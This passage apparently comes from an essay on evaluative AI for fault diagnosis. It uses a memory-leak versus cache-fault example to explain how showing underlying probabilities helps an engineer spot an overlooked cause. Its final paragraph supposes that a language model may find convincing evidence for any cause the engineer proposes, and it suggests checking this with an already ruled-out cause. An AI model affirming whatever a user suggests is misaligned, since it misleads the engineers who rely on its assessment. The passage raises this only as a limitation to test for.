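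An AI could make such an omission easier to notice by showing the probabilities behind each weight. Suppose an error message appears in 2% of memory leaks and 1% of cache faults. Its weight supports a leak, because leaks produce the message twice as often. But the message is rare with either cause, so an engineer who sees both percentages has a reason to look for another cause.

Evaluative AI also lets the engineer add a hypothesis, which a fixed list does not allow. A system like Le's can assess only the answers its designers included, while a language model can discuss any cause the engineer suggests. But a model that can be confident in several contradictory answers might also find convincing evidence for any cause the engineer proposes. The engineer could easily test this by asking for evidence about a cause they have already ruled out.
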